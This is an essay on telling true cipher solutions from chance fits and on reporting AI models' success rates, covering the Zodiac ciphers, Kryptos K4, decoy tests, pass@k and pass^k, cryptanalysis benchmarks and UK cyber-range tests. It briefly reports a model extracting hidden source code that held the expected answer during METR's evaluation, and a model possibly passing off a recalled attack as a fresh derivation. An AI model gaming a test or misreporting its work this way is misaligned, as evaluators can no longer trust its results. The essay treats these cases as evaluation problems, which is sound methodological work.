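But the constraints came after the solution. The notebook calculates how surprising the solution is under "some of the assumptions it suggests we should have used all along". Oranchak also counts eight equally natural versions of the grid. If the two cases have produced 200 thirteen-letter names, including aliases and alternative spellings, the eight grids give 1,600 combinations, and at least one chance fit is about what we should expect.

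Other codebreakers mostly rejected the solution when Oranchak asked them. Klaus Schmeh called it indistinguishable from coincidence. George Lasry thought no decryption of so short a text could have any value. Bill Briere, a former US government codebreaker, found it entirely unconvincing and observed that many combinations of method and key will each yield exactly one suspect's name. Baber had said that Bruce Schneier confirmed the solution, but Schneier told Oranchak that he had pointed out the same flaws to Baber. Satoshi Tomokiyo was the most sympathetic. He agreed that the NSA veterans had found a chain of very strong coincidences, but considered the name one of many possible solutions. He suggested trying to find Ed Giorgio's own name with the same scheme.

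Expert endorsement is also a check that sometimes accepts false solutions. In 2017 a television documentary presented a solution to the Zodiac killer's 340-sign cipher, which was still unsolved. Schmeh counted four renowned codebreakers who had called it correct, including Ed Scheidt, who designed the cipher systems for Kryptos. In ScienceBlogs' *Here’s the solution of the second Zodiac cryptogram or maybe not* (2017), Schmeh called the solution obviously wrong. Oranchak's team found the true text three years later, confirming that he was right. A false solution to the 13-sign cipher may never be corrected this way, because a true reading would look no better than thousands of false ones.

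Baber describes his reading as an investigative tool, not as evidence. That would be a fair use of a weak check if the investigation then relied on something stronger. He told Fox News that Los Angeles detectives had approached a suspect's family for DNA, which could settle the matter without the cipher. The police did not immediately respond to the outlet, and the FBI declined to comment. In late October 2026, still without a result, a Hungarian news site ran a headline announcing that AI had worked out who the killer was (Králl (2026), in *Az AI megfejtette, ki volt a Zodiákus gyilkos*), though the article uses the word "allegedly". A false reading that accuses a person does far more harm than a misread diplomatic letter, so by the reasoning of Stroebl and colleagues, the right number of attempts at such a cipher with such a check may be zero.

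### Two readings of K4

Sanborn's clues for K4 give two passages of the plaintext and their positions. EASTNORTHEAST begins at the 22nd of the 97 letters and BERLINCLOCK at the 64th. Anyone can check a proposed plaintext against these clues in a minute.

Glanz (2025) proposes as the plaintext a sentence about finding the Großer Stern, a square in Berlin, using a clock and a compass bearing. The sentence has only 88 letters, with EASTNORTHEAST beginning at the 9th and BERLINCLOCK at the 35th. It therefore cannot be the plaintext if each ciphertext letter stands for one plaintext letter, as Sanborn has said is true of the passage he revealed. Glanz nevertheless reports a probability of at most 0.0001 that the result is due to chance, because 10,000 randomized decodes produced nothing comparable.

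The trials show only that random decoding seldom yields a sentence like this one, but Glanz's procedure was not random. It built a coherent instruction around the two known passages and favored themes from the rest of the sculpture. A proper comparison would apply the same procedure to 10,000 scrambled ciphertexts, with the same freedom to look for a theme, and count how many produced an equally pleasing sentence, which might well be most of them.

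The plaintext proposed in Belanger's *Kryptos K4 Plaintext* (2025) passes the simple test. It has 97 letters, with both known passages in the right places, and includes the words WOMAN DECRYPTS MAGIC JOLTS. But Belanger knew the passages before he began, so getting them right is not evidence for the rest. His method requires three books, two of them by or about Samuel Beckett. He applies dozens of layers of running keys, shifts and rearrangements, using clues from one layer to help determine the next. He finally extracts the plaintext from a grid made by 17 layers.

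If a solver could choose freely among 17 letters at each position, no message would be long enough to have only one sensible reading, since even ten choices per letter are too many. Belanger uses markers and keys to guide the selection, but he would need to show that they leave no real choice, by writing out the rule so that somebody else arrives at the same 97 letters. He says he is not completely sure of the answer and that a careful explanation is still needed. Testing his text with Paradigm's checker would now cost a dollar.

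### Some language must come first

The Voynich manuscript is a fifteenth-century book in a script that nobody can read. Bradley Hauer and Grzegorz Kondrak tried to identify its language by computer in *Decoding Anagrammed Texts Written in an Unknown Language and Script* (2016). On ordinary texts enciphered by simple substitution, their best method picked the right language out of 380 in 97 percent of cases. Their results for the manuscript pointed to Hebrew. They assumed that the scribe had left out vowels and rearranged the letters within each word, and they needed some spelling corrections and Google Translate to produce an opening sentence in which a woman makes recommendations to a priest.

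A program that ranks 380 languages will put one of them first even if the book is gibberish or its language is not on the list. The 97 percent figure is not evidence that the top language is correct here, because it applies to texts that really were in one of the 380 languages and under the kind of cipher the program expected. A rule that accepts the top language has a false acceptance rate of 100 percent on texts with no message.

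The next stage is also weak because it allows letters to be rearranged. With 22 letters and no vowels, there are 10,648 possible three-letter strings, but only 2,024 sets of letters if order doesn't matter. A dictionary with a few thousand three-letter words could cover a large share of those sets, so many random strings could be rearranged into real words. Hauer and Kondrak were more careful than the headlines that followed, acknowledging that the result might come from the freedom of anagramming combined with a language model rather than from Hebrew in the manuscript.

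One could test this by generating nonsense text with the same word lengths and letter frequencies as the manuscript and running the whole procedure on it. If Hebrew or some other language often ranks first by the same margin and yields an equally good first sentence, the original result is not evidence for Hebrew. If that rarely happens, Hebrew deserves serious attention.

### Fixing the rule and keeping a log

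The easiest protection is to write down the acceptance rule before the search. For a letter in an unknown diplomatic code, the rule might require the key to produce continuous French in a withheld third of the text, with no more than two changes to the transcription. However, a true reading may break the rule for reasons nobody foresaw. A rule that demanded perfect decryption would have rejected the correct solution to the Zodiac killer's 340-sign cipher, because he made mistakes in it. A user can relax the rule afterwards, but should then treat the reading as a candidate and test the relaxed rule on new material.

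A log of every attempt is also easy to keep, since software can save the prompts, outputs and abandoned methods automatically. Without one, nobody can work out how many chances the check had to accept a false solution. Baber's account of how he narrowed 71 million names to one is useful to critics because it gives the outline of a log. It would be more useful if it gave the reason for every cut and the date he adopted it. No log can include the attempts of strangers who gave up and told no one, so a reading of a very famous cipher should face a stricter check than the logged attempts alone would justify.

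### Raising the threshold

A user who plans many attempts can apply a stricter check to each reading. To keep the chance of any wrong acceptance below 5 percent over *k* attempts, *f* should be no more than about 0.05/*k*. That limit is one in 6,000 for 300 attempts and one in 200,000 for 10,000 attempts.

Ten times as many attempts require about 3.3 more bits of evidence, roughly what one extra letter of English provides. A message of 300 letters has plenty of text to provide this, so the user can set the threshold almost as high as they like, but a message of 13 signs has no spare letters to provide the extra evidence.

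A higher threshold can also reject the correct solution. The true plaintext of Schmeh's 24-letter Playfair challenge only just passed Bean and Helm's threshold, so a slightly higher one would have removed it along with many wrong readings. Raising the threshold helps only if it reduces *f* faster than *p*, which it may not do for very short messages.

### Decoy ciphers

All of this assumes the user knows *f*, but users seldom do. A tester can measure it directly with decoys, which are ciphertexts that contain no message or whose message the tester already knows. The tester gives them to the same agents, with the same prompt, time limit and check as the real cipher, and counts the wrong readings that pass the check.

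If the check accepts nothing in *N* decoy runs, *f* is probably below 3/*N*, because a false acceptance rate of 3/*N* would produce *N* clean runs only about 5 percent of the time. A hundred clean runs therefore show only that *f* is probably below about 3 percent. Showing that it is probably below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean runs, which cost $6,000 at $2 per run or $60,000 at $20 per run.

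The cost grows with the size of the planned search:

| Planned attempts | Largest acceptable *f* | Clean decoy runs needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60 |
| 300 | 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

The decoys need about sixty times as many runs as the search, and few users will pay for that many. But a small number of decoys can still expose a bad check. If *f* is 10 percent, thirty decoys have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one wrong acceptance. Running thirty would have been worthwhile before announcing any of the solutions described here.

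When the check is a program, the tester can avoid most of the slow, costly agent runs by scoring wrong plaintexts directly. A scoring program can judge millions of them in an afternoon, which measures how often the check accepts text unrelated to the cipher. This rate will understate *f* for agents that can see the score, because they will keep adjusting a reading until it passes. The tester should therefore use the wrong plaintexts to set the threshold, and a smaller number of full agent runs to see whether agents can still produce false solutions that pass.

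Good decoys resemble the real cipher. Shuffling its signs removes the message, but also destroys patterns that might have led an agent to a false solution. Enciphering an unrelated letter from the same period keeps more of those patterns. It also shows how often the agents find a true solution, so one set of runs gives estimates of both *p* and *f*. The agents must not be able to tell which ciphers are decoys. This is difficult to ensure with K4 or the Zodiac ciphers, which any current model will recognize, and much easier with an obscure enciphered letter from an archive.

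Tomokiyo's suggestion about Giorgio's name is a decoy test that changes the answer and keeps the cipher. If the scheme failed to match one decoy name, that would prove little, since not every name has repeated letters in the right places. But testing a few hundred names of people who could not have been the killer could show how often the scheme produces a false match.

Testing the rest of the Zodiac argument would be much harder, because it rests on what the investigators found out about one man after they had his name. Baber told Fox News that the decipherment alone took nine months. At that pace, sixty decoys would take 45 years. A practical substitute would give researchers twenty names that fit the cipher equally well, without telling them which one the team prefers, and let them spend a week looking for connections to famous crimes. If they found impressive connections for several of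 the names, the coincidences around the chosen name would lose most of their value as evidence.

Some communities simply reject every proposed solution to certain ciphers. In 2021 an online forum deleted a proposed solution to the 13-sign cipher within thirty minutes. The moderator said the forum had a general policy against such posts because the cipher was too short to solve, according to Slashdot's *French Engineer Claims He's Solved the Zodiac Killer's Final Code*. This policy has a false acceptance rate of zero, but it would also reject a correct solution. With only 13 signs and no other evidence, the forum could not have recognized a correct solution anyway.

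## Reporting success rates for reasoning models

Jaff's post about Claude Fable 5.1 solving the Cyphral Distich is a poor guide to how the model would do on a historian's own enciphered letter, because Fable chose that cipher itself, after months in which other models had failed. The prompt also included an instruction to look online at Fable's own strongest results, especially in mathematics, and encouragement that a cipher should be easy by comparison.

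### The missing denominator

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Which attempts to count depends on what the reader wants to know:

| What the reader wants to know | What to count |
|---|---|
| How often Fable solves the Distich | All its attempts at the Distich |
| How often it solves a cipher of its own choosing | Every cipher it looked at, including those it dropped |
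| How often it solves a cipher that a historian chooses | Every cipher in a set that somebody else picked |
| Whether it is better than earlier models | Attempts by each model at the same ciphers |

Jaff describes one attempt at the Distich and gives no numbers for the rest. The second count may exist, because the agent's closing report mentions an updated file called FAMOUS-CIPHERS-STATUS.md. Judging by its name, the file lists the ciphers the agent had considered. The numerator is also smaller than it looks, because the two ciphers Fable solved both came from Urquhart and depended on the same idea.

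The comparison with earlier models is the weakest part of the account. Jaff does not name those models or the ciphers they tried, and doubts that they would necessarily fail at the Distich. Researchers could still test whether they would, but only without web access and with models trained before 31 August 2026, when Jaff posted the solution.

Encouraging the model seems to be common in this kind of work. A comment under Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) says that Anthropic's researchers kept prompting a Claude model that was reluctant to attack a weakened version of AES, a standard modern cipher. One night they sent a last message of encouragement asking for "genuinly [sic] hard findings". Over the next three days, the model produced a billion output tokens and refined the attack that they published. The commenter says this attack and the one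 on HAWK cost about $100,000 each.

A success rate that depends on such messages may not apply to a user who sends a plain request.

### Four figures from fifty attempts

Even a complete count of attempts can yield very different percentages. Suppose a tester enciphers five letters, keeps the plaintexts sealed, and has a model attempt each cipher ten times, with these invented results:

| Cipher | Correct attempts | Other attempts |
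|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | None |
| B | 9 | One wrong reading |
| C | 4 | Six wrong readings, all different |
| D | 2 | The same wrong reading seven times, and one surrender |
| E | 0 | Ten surrenders |

The tester could truthfully report any of the following:

| Figure | Result | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1 | 50% | A user who will run the model once |
| pass@5 | 75% | A user who can run it five times and has a reliable check |
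| Accuracy after a vote over all ten attempts | 60% | A user who has no check |
| pass^5 | 30% | A user who needs five correct results in a row |

Single-attempt accuracy is 50% (25 of 50 attempts). The pass@5 figure is the average of the five ciphers' values, each calculated with Chen and colleagues' estimator. The vote gives the correct reading for A, B and C. Only four attempts on C are correct, but the correct reading still wins because the wrong ones all differ. The vote fails on D because the wrong readings agree.

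The last figure, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If *c* of *n* attempts at a cipher were correct, the estimate is

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

which is the share of ways to choose *k* attempts that include no failure. For cipher B, 126 of the 252 ways to choose five attempts leave out the wrong one, so pass^5 is 50 percent. It is 100 percent for A and zero for the others, which averages to 30 percent. With *k* at ten, pass@k rises to 80 percent and pass^k falls to 20, so a percentage means little until the reader knows *k* and the counting rule.

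A model can score well on single attempts and still be unreliable over many. One that is right 90 percent of the time gets eight in a row right only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). An archive would need to know this before running a model over thousands of letters without reviewing each result.

The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts at the test's retail tasks but succeeded eight times out of eight only 25 percent of the time. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been about 2 percent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that raising the single-attempt rate to the power *k* gives the chance of *k* successes in *k* runs only when the runs are independent, and for an average over many tasks, the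 tasks must also be equally hard. GPT-4o probably succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and rarely on others.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) shows how much the choice of figure can matter when comparing newer models. It covers 507 business tasks, with twenty attempts at each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 percent of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was only 17.6 percent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts (58.3 percent) but second on pass^20 (46.9 percent), so most of its successes must have come from tasks it solved almost every time. Based on coverage, Kimi-K3 would be at least as good a choice as the other two for a search with a good check, but it would be a poor choice for unattended work.

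A small number of trials can make pass^k look more precise than it is. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, and the formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2 percent, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, that chance is 17 percent. The formula is right on average over many sets of ten trials, but the estimate from one set can be far off. Nine successes would have given 20 percent, and ten would have given 100. For pass@k, *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) advises drawing two to four times as many samples as *k*, which would be sensible for pass^k too.

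A tester with a small set of ciphers may do better to publish the counts themselves. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never solves. In the invented example, the model always solves A, sometimes solves B to D, and never solves E. A user can then see that more attempts could help with D, and that E probably needs a different approach.

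All these formulas assume that one attempt does not affect the next, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Jaff's agent finished by updating its memory for later sessions. If it tried the Distich again with that memory, the new run would not count as an independent attempt.

### When one success is enough

A single success is sometimes enough evidence. For example, one verified break-in shows that a model can break into a company's network. An attacker can try repeatedly and will usually know when an attack has worked, so pass@k is the right figure for this threat, and a low single-attempt success rate is little reassurance.

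The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. If an attacker had the same 30 percent chance each time, ten attempts would give a 97 percent chance of at least one success.

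The institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
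|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

This is a much better basis for a success rate than Jaff's account, because the testers chose the target and reported the failures. The headline still highlighted GPT-6.2 Astra's run of 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median time. "Completed" also needs an explanation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. It is reasonable to leave out that run, but not runs in which the agent itself ran out of time or crashed its own programs.

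Twelve successes out of twelve do not mean that the true rate is 100 percent. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends Bayesian estimates with credible intervals, which give the range where the true rate probably lies. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely beforehand, the results are:

| Result | Average estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 67% | 16% to 99% |
| 3 of 10 | 33% | 11% to 61% |
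| 12 of 12 | 93% | 75% to 99.8% |

If the true success rate were 75 percent, the chance of eight successes in a row would be only 10 percent. So AISI's result is conclusive evidence that the ability exists, and good but incomplete evidence that it is dependable. All the runs attacked the same network, where a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. A high success rate there may not carry over to other networks. The first row of the table applies only to an attempt that somebody planned to report whatever happened, and is too favorable for an attempt that people heard about because it succeeded.

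A single report may include success rates calculated in different ways. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 59 percent on one set of security tests. On another set, it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges (91 percent) at least once. The second set may be easier, but part of the gap may come from counting a challenge as solved after a single success.

### How much a score moves by chance

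The randomness that makes repeated attempts worthwhile also makes test scores vary from run to run. To measure this variation, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran each of nine small models twenty times on three sets of mathematics problems, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random choices. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on small sets such as AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

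Scores also depended on details that readers rarely see. Adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words, changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed them by up to 8 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise averaging at least ten runs on such small sets. The developers whose models they surveyed had used between 1 and 64 runs.

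These models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and are far behind current ones, whose scores may vary less. But chance alone produces some of the noise. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of ten ciphers, its score will have a standard deviation of 16 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 5 points, but doesn't show whether the ten ciphers are typical of those historians care about.

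Very low success rates are the hardest to measure. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to predict pass@k for large *k* from a fixed number of attempts, and stresses the uncertainty that tiny success rates cause. A run of failures may mean a small chance of success or none at all, and the same is true of failed attempts on an unsolved cipher.

### Whether pass@k can show what training adds

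This difficulty is central to a dispute that began in 2025. Developers improve reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of output more likely. Many researchers believed that this taught models new ways to reason. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that belief in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing trained models with the base models they came from.

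The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics set, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more problems than the trained version at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve at all. They contrasted this with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output and can pick up new reasoning patterns.

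A large *k* rewards guessing, but guessing does not explain the result. An AIME problem has only a thousand possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one on 64 percent of the problems. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind rare successes. The base model solved 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, and 24 of them had at least one sound line of reasoning. On AIME it was five of six, after they set aside one unclear case. They also found the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses almost never pass the tests.

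The conclusion about ability is less secure. A trained model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts will fail 128 attempts in a row about half the time, so failure at *k* = 128 does not show that the model cannot solve the problem. Most users would also say that a model has gained ability if it goes from solving a problem once in 100 attempts to solving it in half of them. The finding concerns the training methods of early 2025, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of training problems, can extend a model's ability beyond that of its base model.

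When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested small models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, they found that reinforcement learning brought little or no statistically significant gain, even on single attempts. Some of the improvements that the two sides were trying to explain may have been noise.

For a codebreaker, the practical lesson is to measure candidate models at the number of attempts they intend to make.

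### Test sets with certain answers

An unsolved historical cipher is a poor test item because the tester may never know whether an answer is right. Testers can encipher new text instead. For *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) wrote 262 plaintexts with the help of GPT-4o and human experts, then enciphered each with nine methods to make 2,358 problems. The model is given three example pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, then has to decipher a new message exactly.

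Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 45 percent, and OpenAI's o1 was second with 41 percent. Scores varied widely by cipher. Claude solved 83 percent of the messages in ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places and is common on the internet, but only 2 percent of those in Vigenère. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found a similar pattern, and suggested that models without extended reasoning understood mainly the ciphers that appear often in training data. It also found that GPT models often produced text that was close to the original but not exact. A tester should therefore report exact matches and the share of correct letters separately.

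These scores are out of date. No CipherBank results seem to have been published for the models of late 2026, and an agent that can write an Enigma simulator should find most of these ciphers easy. The task also differs from a historian's because the model is given three solved messages in the same cipher, which a historian rarely has.

The most informative recent test set, *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), covers modern cryptography. It contains 191 schemes, mostly unsuccessful entries in competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency. An agent studies a scheme's code and writes a program to attack it, and the testers run that program against new secret keys. If random guessing would win half the rounds, the program must win at least 17 of 20, which would happen by luck about once in 800 tries.

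The 49 schemes in Tier 1 have known practical attacks. Tier 2 has 142 with no published attack that is fast enough to run in the test, and agents also attack weakened versions of these. The results, with a limit of two hours except in the last row, were:

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, easy version | Tier 2, hard version | Tier 2, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
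| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours | 95.9% | 48.6% | 22.5% | 15.6% |

The two-hour scores are pass@2, because a scheme counts as broken if either of two runs succeeds. A single overall percentage would hide how steeply success falls from one tier to the next. With sixteen hours, Mythos 5 solved 57 tasks that it had failed with two, mostly because it could finish attacks it had already worked out. It also failed 12 that it had solved with two hours, which Fluri and colleagues attribute to chance.

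A scheme can count as "broken" for different reasons. The five models broke 14 different schemes at full strength within two hours, but only two of those breaks relied on a flaw in the design, while two relied on gaps in the specification and ten on bugs in the code that the inventors had submitted. An attack that exploits a bug is real, but it doesn't show that the scheme itself is weak.

The table also omits GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest public models of the time, because their safeguards blocked the tests. Their missing scores should not count as zeros. A report on historical ciphers should likewise count refusals separately from failed attempts.

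### Answers the model may already have

Known answers carry their own risk, because a model may have seen them in training. Almost every attack on the Tier 1 schemes is old and public. Fluri and colleagues barred the agents from searching for the attacks and found no such searches, but a model can recall an attack without searching. Mythos 5 wrote of one scheme that "known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles". Such an instruction cannot remove what a model remembers, and may lead it to present a recalled solution as a new derivation.

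One scheme, AIMer, served as a control because its best attack was published in May 2026, after the models' stated training cutoffs. An attack is harder when the attacker can observe fewer variations of one computation, and the published method works with as few as 11. Two of six models succeeded with unlimited variations and two with 25, but none succeeded with 15 or 11, and none rediscovered the published method. These results suggest that the successful models derived their attacks rather than recalling them, but that the models were well short of the experts.

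The same experiment shows how unreliable single runs are. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both succeeded with 25 variations but failed with an unlimited supply, although more data can only make the attack easier. Opus 4.7 had recalled textbook figures for the resources an attack needs and abandoned the approach that worked for Opus 4.8, so memory can also lower a score.

Agents can also find answers in the test environment. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one of them. METR's measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated such cheating. The reported ability will differ depending on whether an evaluator counts these attempts as successes or failures, so a report should say how many there were.

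The safest test for historical ciphers uses an unpublished letter and a new random key. If the plaintext comes from a printed edition, a model may recognize a few words and remember the rest, even with a new key. Walker (2026), in *A Case Study*, instead tested models on more than sixty hidden messages in a novel that exists only in print. That is a reasonable precaution, but results from one unusual book cannot show how a model would do on diplomatic letters, and every published description of the puzzles makes the next test less secure.

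### A reporting form

The form below lists what a reader needs to turn a claimed solution into a success rate. The second column describes an invented search on an unread French letter of 412 signs, and the third gives what Jaff reports about the Distich.

| Item | Invented search | Jaff's account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | One letter, named before the first attempt | The agent chose, after looking over several ciphers |
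| Attempts | 80 started, 3 lost to a server fault, 77 completed | One described, earlier ones not counted |
| Models | Model A: 5 correct of 48. Model B: 1 correct of 29 | Fable 5.1, earlier models not named |
| Prompt | Published in full, no later messages | Summarized, including the encouragement, no later messages |
| Outside help | Web access, with every search logged | Web access |
| Cost | $880 for all runs and $480 for review | 176,000 tokens for the successful run |
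| Stopping rule | Complete all 80, even after a success | Not given |
| Rejected readings | 9, all kept | Not given |
| Surrenders | 62 | Not given |
| Check | A key from the first two thirds must give continuous French in the rest | A fixed rule, 32 letters in each line, and a rhyme |
| Decoy ciphers | 40 runs, no reading accepted | None reported |
| Exceptions | Two nulls, one sign corrected from the scan, four signs that occur only once | One Latin phrase counted as a single word |

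A reader can work out from the second column that 6 of 77 attempts succeeded, or 8 percent, with a credible interval of about 4 to 16 percent. Model A's apparent advantage over model B could easily be due to chance, because B had only one success.

The reader can also work out the cost of each correct reading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* advises dividing the whole cost, including failed attempts and review, by the number of successes. Here, $1,360 divided by six correct readings is about $227 each. Counting only the successful runs would give $11 each. Someone planning a similar search should budget for more than $227, since they cannot know in advance which attempts will fail. If each attempt has an 8 percent chance of success, a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes about 36 attempts, or about $400 before review.

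The form should include the stopping rule because the rule changes what the other numbers mean. If the user had stopped after a first success on the third attempt, the report would show one success in three, and a reader might take 33 percent for the model's success rate. Completing all 80 attempts avoids this. A user who can't continue after a success should at least state that they stopped there.

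Most people who solve a cipher at home will not have run 80 attempts or any decoys, which is fine if the reading passes a strong check. They can still fill in the form from memory, writing "unknown" where they kept no record. Jaff could probably complete much of the third column from saved sessions, starting with the names of the other models and the ciphers they failed to solve.
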